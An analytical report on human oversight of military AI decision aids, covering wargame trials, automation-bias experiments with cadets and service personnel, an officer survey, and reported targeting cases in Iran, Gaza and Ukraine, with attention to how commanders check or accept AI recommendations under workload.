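Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a problem with how people responded to a bad plan. On 18 July 2025, students on a course for staff officers of theatre armies, the Army's regional headquarters, played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the organisers allowed it.

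Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players kept reasoning from the plan instead of thinking the problem through afresh. Thirty minutes into the game, they realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. Even then, one player said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Donovan saved the team the work of writing a first plan, but the team lost time when it had to abandon that plan. A team without AI can also become attached to a bad idea, especially if a senior colleague suggests it, and Wilcox and Metcalf give no comparable result for such a team. The game shows that staff officers can anchor on a machine's plan, but not how often they do.

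Earlier that month, Army strategists on a basic course had drafted US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. But they left out Taiwan throughout the exercise, and Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot come up with an explanation or possibility that nothing in its data or instructions suggests.

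One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The students missed Taiwan too, and Donovan might well have listed it if they had asked where else the crisis could spread. Donovan also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The exercise does suggest that officers shouldn't count on a tool to point out what they have overlooked if they ask it only about issues they already have in mind.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They advise planners to think about a problem before giving it to the software, and to stop using the software when they no longer understand the plan. Both steps would protect understanding but use up some of the time the software saves.

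Less experienced planners may gain more from AI tools than experienced ones. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in a wargame at the Army Command and General Staff College in November 2025, AI helped novice planners get through more work and apply doctrine in greater depth. A novice who forgets a planning step benefits from a reminder, but a general with 30 years' service may already know the step and need different help.

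### An older test that measured workload

The US Army Research Institute published workload scores for an AI tool in 2020, before language models became widespread in military planning. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Systems Improve Information-Gathering Efficiency in Army Mission Command Processes?*, Stothart, Burland and colleagues (2020) recruited eight retired majors and lieutenant colonels and one Army civilian. The nine participants averaged about 25 years' service. Each tried to answer 90 questions about Army doctrine, 30 with each of three search methods.

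The three methods were an ordinary search through a folder of PDF files, a commercial AI search system, and a version of that system with additional training on Army terms, which interpreted "MDMP", for example, as the military decision-making process. Different participants used the methods in different orders, so practice did not favour any one of them.

| Search method | Correct answers among those scored | Share correct |
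|---|---|---|
| PDF search | 100 of 158 | 63% |
| General AI system | 109 of 152 | 72% |
| Army AI system | 102 of 174 | 59% |

Overall, people were neither faster nor significantly more accurate with the AI systems than with the PDF search. They found correct answers faster with the Army version than with the general one, but were less likely to be right.

After each session, the participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on the mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration of a task. Their scores did not differ significantly between the three methods. With nine people, though, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. It also lost 295 of the 810 possible results to computer problems.

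The participants already knew the doctrine well and had only three hours of training on the AI systems, so they may have had little to gain from them. Current language models are far more capable than the 2020 software, so its scores are a poor basis for predicting theirs. The experiment's methods remain more useful than its scores, because it measured speed, accuracy, confidence and workload for the same people and so could show that one system was faster but led to more errors.

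### The commander's load, understanding and errors

The Air Force has collected similar data, but its published accounts of DASH contain no workload scores. Specialists in human performance recorded workload during DASH 2, and a photograph in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by the U.S. Air Force, shows researchers analysing it at another DASH experiment in July 2026. Elizabeth Frost, who led that experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in the same article that well-designed software can free up an operator's mental resources. She may be right, but without the scores outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was or whether it lasted when the pace increased.

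The Army made lower cognitive load one of the goals of Ivy Mass, a division-scale exercise with NGC2 in May 2026. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, report the goal but no result for it. Ellis commanded the division from an armoured vehicle that carried part of the system, so at least one senior officer has used these tools in a realistic trial. The figures he has given publicly cover how fast his division fired, but not how many decisions he made himself or how well he understood them.

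It is also unclear how well people in DASH understood the plans they accepted. A battle manager may pick the top plan because it is clearly better than the next one, or just because it is at the top. Asking why the plan was better and what would make it fail would show which reason applied. The published results count and score plans but do not include answers to such questions.

The trial results do not show how many bad plans got past the people checking them. The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the share of the best tool's plans that were usable. If a tool that good offered 300 plans, nine would be unusable. A careful crew might reject all nine, but a tired one might accept some, so a tool that was safe in the morning could be dangerous after ten hours of continuous work.

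All these trials either compare work with AI to work without it or report only how a unit performed with it. None increases AI output in steps to find the point at which people start to make more mistakes, the way Marusich and colleagues increased the number of reports per target from one to five to nine. Scale AI, which sells Donovan and so has reason to praise such trials, describes current experiments with AI in wargames as "weakly instrumented" and says they produce too little comparative evidence.

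Armed forces are expanding their use of these tools without waiting for better measurements. In July 2026 the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026), although Ellis described it as "functional but not optimized". The headquarters of I Corps, commanded by a three-star general, would receive it next.

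## Do officers weigh AI advice soundly?

An officer who doesn't have time to check every AI recommendation has to choose which ones to check. Suppose a decision aid makes 60 recommendations during a shift, six of them wrong, and the officer has time to check 15. A random 15 would include one or two of the wrong ones on average. An officer with a good sense of when to doubt the software might catch four or five in the same time.

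Officers can trust AI advice too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Sound rejection |

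The table leaves out missed warnings, because in those cases there is no advice to follow or reject.

Algorithm aversion wastes time and can kill people, though it may look like the safer mistake. If the officer rejects 20 of the 54 good recommendations and the staff spend half an hour redoing each one, they lose ten hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the USS Vincennes as a fatal example. By their account, the cruiser's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

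An officer who weighs AI advice soundly follows it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A low rate of just one kind of error is weak evidence of this, because an officer can avoid following bad advice by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting good advice by accepting everything.

### West Point cadets and unknown aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become junior officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each round went as follows:

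1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail.
2. An adviser, which the screen described as either an AI or a human analyst, gave an opinion. The screen also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

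After five practice rounds, everyone played ten more, and a few rounds came without advice. The advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones they had completely hidden a feature that participants needed.

| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
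| Kept own answer when the advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The percentages for all trials understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

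The second row overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues count every case in which the AI was right and the participant did not change answers, but someone whose first answer was already right had no reason to change it. The totals suggest that they included these cases, since 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and an AI gave the advice in about 44 per cent of them. That is roughly 519 rounds, almost exactly the number of trials in the table.

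A rough calculation can separate cadets who already agreed with the AI from those who refused its advice. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' trials, it was right in 258. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so the AI would have confirmed a right answer in about 199 of those trials and corrected a mistake in the other 59. Cadets changed their answers in 29 trials, accepting about half of the corrections they needed. When the AI was wrong, it would have contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and cadets gave in 20 times, or about one in ten.

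Cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice. If only 65 per cent of their first answers were right, they accepted about a third of the good corrections and an eighth of the bad ones. Either way, they seem to have distinguished good advice from bad fairly well. They may have been less confident when they were wrong, which would be a sensible reason to take advice.

The same way of counting also misclassifies shared mistakes. If a cadet and the AI both mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, the cadet would have no reason to change the answer, and the trial would count as a correct rejection of bad advice. In a headquarters, a machine that confirms a commander's mistake could be more dangerous than one that contradicts a correct judgement, because the commander would have less reason to check.

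### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet. Something about the cadets seems to have made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it may have been military training in general, the kind of person West Point admits, or how seriously they took the task.

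The date may also matter, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about the task but a weaker one about how people treat the advice, since many people have seen chatbots make confident-sounding mistakes since 2022. A civilian group tested in 2025 might have been more careful about accepting the advice.

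The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the screen described extensive testing of the adviser, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public did not respond clearly to either. An officer who cannot check everything could use a tool's testing record to decide where to look first. Relying on the testing record did not help in this experiment, because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. It could do harm if a supplier exaggerated the testing, just as swapped reliability labels slowed the players in Marusich's command task.

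Kahn and colleagues did not test missed warnings. Every participant looked at every aircraft, and when they received no advice, the round ended without a second chance to answer. A general is probably more exposed to this error than a cadet looking at a picture on a screen, because the general does not see the reports that software has filtered out.

### A gunner who can see the target

People may also ignore AI advice because they trust what they see for themselves. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested this with 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party with a remotely controlled weapon. The cadet watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching with an object such as a rifle or a camera. The cadet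 could click a mouse to shoot, but the rules allowed this only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they could see not to rely on the labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a strong tendency to follow the labels would probably have shown up.

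The cadets had one stranger to watch and could see the rifle for themselves. A corps commander who reads that an enemy brigade has left a forest 80 kilometres away cannot see the forest. The commander can ask for the images or question an analyst, but both take time, and the answer may depend on the same software. The cadets' willingness to ignore a label is therefore weak evidence that generals will question a summary of distant events.

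The West Point results have a similar limit. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because people could not confirm the answer from the picture. Much of a general's work is like those rounds, since a general cannot confirm a judgment about an enemy's intentions by counting visible features.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports a larger study that used a more realistic tool. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision aid that a military uses for targeting, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. With so many participants, most can't have been senior officers.

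The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, allowed for two possible results. Participants might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky's later essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. The three researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed such bias without testing for it, but cautions that this is a single study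 with clear limitations.

Participants were most wary when civilians were most at risk. This is encouraging, because an officer with time to check only ten of 50 strikes should usually start with those that could do the most harm.

However, a soldier who approves fewer AI-recommended strikes is not necessarily rejecting correct advice out of algorithm aversion. The soldier may know how reliable the unit's intelligence officers are but not how often the software is wrong, in which case it would be reasonable to hold the software to a stricter standard. The stricter standard would be a mistake only if the soldier had good grounds to think the software was at least as reliable as the officers.

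People can also be suspicious of AI and still approve too much. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 strikes when the information comes from a person and 80 of 100 when it comes from software. They are more cautious about the software, but if 40 of the 100 strikes rest on bad information, they have still approved at least 20 that they should have rejected. Comparing the two approval rates does not reveal these mistakes. To measure rubber-stamping, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many are approved, as Kahn and colleagues did.

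### What explanations add

The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in a blog post, attributes this to "explainable AI" features, which show users the basis for a recommendation. These features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment showed three pieces of source data for each strike. Reading the data takes time, so providing it saves time overall only if it replaces a longer check, such as a call to an analyst.

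An explanation should help officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, not just make them more willing to approve. Suppose 20 of 100 recommended strikes are based on bad information. Without explanations, officers approve 60 of the 80 good ones and five of the bad ones. If explanations raised those numbers to 75 and six, they would be very useful. If they raised them to 75 and 15, officers would trust the software more and make three times as many dangerous mistakes. The gap between AI and human sources could close in either case.

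Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A busy general could encounter both kinds. A one-line reason such as "matches known launcher pattern" takes two seconds to read and sounds convincing, but does not help the general judge whether the match is wrong. A page of probabilities might contain evidence of an error, but the general may not have time to find it.

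The source was not the only thing that affected approvals. The reader who commented on Schneier's post notes that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An army could correct every error in the two-by-two table, and some officers could still approve strikes out of anger.

### What war-college officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military will draw many of its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. They are the most relevant participants in the studies covered here, but the survey is the least direct test of whether officers weigh AI advice soundly. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, also by Lushenko, reports nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, meaning the officers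 were chosen because they were easy to reach, not to be representative.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from one to five. A computer randomly varied nine features of the technology, so comparing average ratings at different levels of one feature, such as accuracy, gives an estimate of its effect. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one, where 0.5 is neutral.

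| Feature | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 at the highest level, 0.59 at the lowest |
| Human control | 0.68 when people and software share control, 0.59 when the AI is fully autonomous |
| Purpose | 0.68 for collecting intelligence, lower for strikes |
| Civilian deaths | 0.47 at the highest level |
| Friendly lives saved | 0.58 at the lowest level |
| Contribution to the mission | 0.67 when high |
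| Regulation | 0.67 under international rules, 0.66 under American rules, lower with none |
| Air, ground or space technology | No clear effect |
| Which other countries use it | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust in AI the most. Going from the fewest deaths to the most cut trust by 0.31, or about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. The highest level of accuracy raised trust by 0.11, or a little under half a point. The officers also trusted AI less when people operated it entirely by hand, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible.

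These preferences are sensible and do not suggest that officers accept AI advice uncritically. Lushenko also included the same scenario at the start and end of the survey and found 87 per cent agreement between the answers, so most officers were not choosing ratings at random.

### Why stated trust is not performance

The officers judged descriptions of a technology, not its advice, and the survey included its accuracy. In a war, a commander has to work out whether a system that was 95 per cent accurate last month still is, now that the enemy has started using better decoys. An officer can judge well how much accuracy to demand and still fail to notice that it has fallen.

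The West Point experiment offers some direct evidence that people's attitudes to AI can differ from how well they use it. Cadets and the public had almost the same average trust scores on a questionnaire about AI (0.61 and 0.59), but cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Attitudes to AI also did not predict which individuals would follow its advice. Asking generals whether they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how they will use it in practice.

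Officers may also use tools they do not trust. One of Lushenko's respondents wrote that they would never fully trust AI, but had to balance this against the large part it would play in the future. Lushenko also notes that officers may have to adopt AI if their superiors order it. A sceptical colonel who has to clear 40 recommendations before a briefing might accept most of them anyway.

Officers have good reason to value accuracy most in an AI tool, but it can also make them less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. That supports the INSS argument that people question a system less as it proves reliable. The more accurate tool could still lead to fewer mistakes overall, because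 it gives bad advice less often.

Lushenko's survey is also less direct evidence about high-level decisions than the paper's title suggests. Officers read descriptions of a technology that an army was using in battle, with a given number of deaths and lives saved. They did not weigh a recommendation about, say, whether to commit a reserve. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree could add questions about deterrence or ending a war. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

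The survey still helps to show how far results from cadets apply to senior officers. In November 2023 Lushenko gave it to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities. According to Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, particularly when AI contributed most to the mission. If behaviour follows attitudes at all, senior officers may be less likely than cadets to follow bad advice, but more likely to reject good advice and give their staffs unnecessary work.

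### One recommendation at a time

These studies count against the idea that people in uniform automatically accept whatever a machine recommends. The West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice, the Australian cadets seem to have ignored the labels, and the Israeli personnel were more cautious about AI than about human analysts. But none of the researchers varied how many recommendations people received. A West Point cadet judged ten aircraft, an Australian cadet watched 12 clips and a war-college officer rated nine descriptions. They did this one item at a time and had no other task.

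The order of work probably mattered too. Kahn's participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and keeping it took no effort. An officer working from a ranked list of targets may see the recommendation first and can accept it with one click. Someone who tends to do whatever is easiest would therefore keep their own answer in the experiment but accept the software's in a targeting cell. Thinking a case through before consulting the software, as Wilcox and Metcalf advise, might protect officers, but they would be most tempted to skip that step when they had the most cases waiting.

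Individual psychology only partly explains careless approval. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes reported target checks of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. Fatigue and pressure from superiors would be hard to reproduce in a short survey. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that the success or failure of decision-support systems in war depends more on organisations than on technology. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if staff follow procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from the people who wrote the procedures.

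Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. In his example, humans might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. An officer could therefore judge each of the 50 correctly and still take part in far more destruction than anyone intended. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, but it means that a commander has to consider the total as well as each target.

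A larger volume could also make each judgement worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 of them are wrong. If officers followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, 8.3 per cent of the time, they would follow one or two of the 20. At 5,000 recommendations a day with the same share of errors, they would follow about eight wrong ones if they stayed as careful, and about 25 if the extra work made them three times as likely to follow wrong advice. Nobody in these experiments worked at anything like that pace, so the results don't show whether officers would stay as careful.

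## What do recent wars show about commanders under a heavy flow of AI output?

The American headquarters that planned the war against Iran worked at a pace that none of those experiments reproduced. Most public information about their work, and about targeting in Gaza, comes from journalists and anonymous officials. This evidence is less exact than laboratory results, but it concerns people who had real deadlines and weapons.

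### Iran: more than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) puts the American total at 5,500 on 11 March, the twelfth day. That is an average of about 460 a day, less than half the first day's count.

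According to the Post, Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign. The Israeli military said that the two countries had already spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and American planners had kept target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, so software did not find 1,000 targets overnight. Maven may have most affected the paperwork. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes.

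People still made the final decisions. A former senior defence official told the Post that lawyers review each target and that a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". The Iran campaign therefore concerns senior officers more directly than any of the trials. However, no public account gives the number of targets any one of them approved or the time spent on each.

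Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He did not name the processes, and the gain depends on which ones he meant. If assembling the case for a target takes three hours and verifying it takes 30 minutes, software that does the assembly in seconds raises verification from a seventh of the total time to nearly all of it. A commander told to go even faster could then save time only by shortening verification.

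Much went well by the military's own measures. Two people familiar with the tools told the Post that the tools had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once held Cooper's job, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it processes data much faster than people do.

The broader judgement about the campaign is harder to defend. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was largely exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November. A headquarters can process every target correctly and still not help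 its commander much to decide whether another 1,000 strikes would end the war.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media say that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images showing a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate school entrance by 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The American record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that record into Maven with the other potential targets, and Maven returned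 the site as a recommended target for the first day.

Anonymous officials and other sources have described several causes:

| Reported cause | Who was involved |
|---|---|
| Intelligence on the site was years out of date | Analysts |
| An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database | Analysts and those who ran the databases |
| Commanders set aside warnings that records were old | Senior officers |
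| Some staff expected Maven to catch old or inconsistent intelligence | Central Command's staff |
| Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site, after cuts from ten people to one | Pentagon leaders and planners |
| The order for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for checks | The administration |

The third cause matters most here. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development system carried warnings about outdated records. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian retelling of the story, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could be added to the strike list. Two of CNN's three sources said commanders overrode the warnings for "expediency".

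If that is accurate, the senior officers had the warning and went ahead, so the volume of data did not hide it from them. But the number of warnings may still have mattered, because the intelligence on many of the listed targets was more than ten years old. If 700 of 1,000 records carry the same warning, it can be true every time and still give a commander no reason to pick out the school from 699 barracks and depots.

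Analysts at Central Command appear to have simply had too much work. They had thousands of records to update before the bombing began and did not finish. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that they updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, such as missile sites, and left many fixed sites largely unverified. This order made sense for protecting American forces but was a poor way to protect civilians, because a fixed site can change its use without becoming a threat. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts, but this was a suggestion, not a finding.

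Some of the neglect also long predated the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against recent imagery, but that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority. The record had been wrong for about a decade, including years when nobody was asking for 1,000 targets in a day.

Accounts of Maven's role differ. Bloomberg's sources say that staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, while CNN's say that commanders ignored warnings. These accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development system and other staff looked only at Maven. In that case, more caution about AI would have helped the staff who relied on Maven for a check it wasn't doing, but not the commanders who ignored a correct warning.

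Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that software could have helped prevent the mistake. But the function also gives commanders more alerts, which will protect civilians only if commanders act on them.

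### What the Pentagon has reported

The Pentagon has published no findings on why the strike happened. Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry pointed to American forces and outdated data. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

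The general submitted a report in April, but Central Command held on to it, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Three sources told Cohen that leaders had also not ordered a standard review of all the intelligence on the strike. A US official disagreed, saying that the investigation was meant to replace that review and that the delay arose because the failures went back years. In July, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask why the school had stayed on the target list and when the report would appear. The report had still not appeared by late November, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article.

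In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This is a legal finding about precautions, and it does not settle whether AI, haste or old records contributed most to the failure.

Wattan also retells a CNN report that intelligence produced with AI led the United States to believe a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials reportedly discovered the error only after they had moved forces to compel an inspection of the ship, and one source thought the incident could have started a war. If the report is right, this one false claim came close to causing more harm than a thousand routine errors, and a commander with little else to read could also have believed it.

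### The critics' case in Washington

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, heard arguments against AI-assisted targeting on 16 September. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI has shortened the process, it is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

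The commission opened with a powerful example of judgement. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. But a three-star commander approving a missile strike never sees a face, with or without AI. To make a similar judgement, the commander needs a recent photograph of the site and somebody with time to look at it.

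Feldstein was more cautious than the other critics. He told the commission that AI can also verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, which are the checks the Minab record needed. He asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that some AI systems are difficult to audit afterwards. The witnesses made a good case that formal approval is weak evidence of control, but they had much less evidence on how often approval had failed.

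### Gaza: Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about hurried approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

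One officer told Abraham that he approved dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

These numbers help show whether officers lacked the time to check names or chose not to use it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 shifts of 12 hours. At ten minutes each, the list would take 514 shifts, or two weeks for 37 officers, whom an army the size of Israel's could find. If a proper check took a whole day, the same two weeks would require more than 2,600 officers, and there would be too many names for the people available. Whether time was short therefore depends on how much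 checking a decision to kill someone requires, which the software does not determine.

The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting doesn't fully fit either version. Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post in December 2024 that Israeli rules had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Either requirement is stricter than a check that the target is male. But Dwoskin also quoted a soldier who said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without confirming the prediction. The 20 seconds may therefore describe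 what some officers did at times, or only the last step of a longer process, rather than a standard for the whole army.

Senior officers had a different role in Gaza than in Iran. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that might each kill up to 20 civilians. By setting this limit in advance, senior commanders avoided a flood of individual requests. Their most important decision was how many civilian deaths to permit, and they made it themselves rather than leaving it to Lavender or being forced into it by a shortage of time.

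The Israeli personnel surveyed in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of AI than of human analysts, which seems to contradict the impression that officers approve names with little scrutiny. But they answered the survey without a superior demanding more targets, and they might behave differently in a targeting cell in the first week of a war.

### Ukraine: a shared map with limited access

Ukraine's main system, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from units on a shared digital map. Its AI tools search video for enemy equipment, and the defence ministry has said they detect about 12,000 items a week. That is more than one a minute, day and night, so a general who received each as an alert would have little time for anything else.

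Delta avoids this partly by tying access to a user's role. A drone unit needs to see the vehicles in its own sector, while a higher headquarters needs to know that an enemy brigade is moving. Restricted access also limits what the Russians would learn from a captured tablet. Limiting access by role works best for reducing the load when problems stay inside one sector. If three neighbouring units each see ten fuel trucks, none of them may think it remarkable, so somebody above them has to notice that there are thirty in total.

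Crews, battalions and brigades make most of the decisions about individual targets in Ukraine. Mysyshyn told the commission in Washington that AI had cut the time for decisions there from hours to minutes. When a crew is hunting a rocket launcher that will soon drive away, a decision may be useful only if it is fast. A general deciding where to send the last reserve may not benefit from the same speed.

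Live video creates a separate attention problem. Ukrainian command posts often follow the fighting on walls of screens, where a colonel can watch a single squad attack a trench. Cerar's experiment with a live map gave tentative evidence that such a view encourages commanders to intervene. Access rules do not prevent this, because the colonel is allowed to watch. Delta is good evidence that armies can keep most detections away from senior officers, but weaker evidence that those officers will stay out of tactical details.

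### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong decision

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was an early relative of today's AI decision aids. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Aegis contained an expert system, software that applies rules written by specialists, and could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically if the crew switched that function on, but people made the decision to fire on Flight 655.

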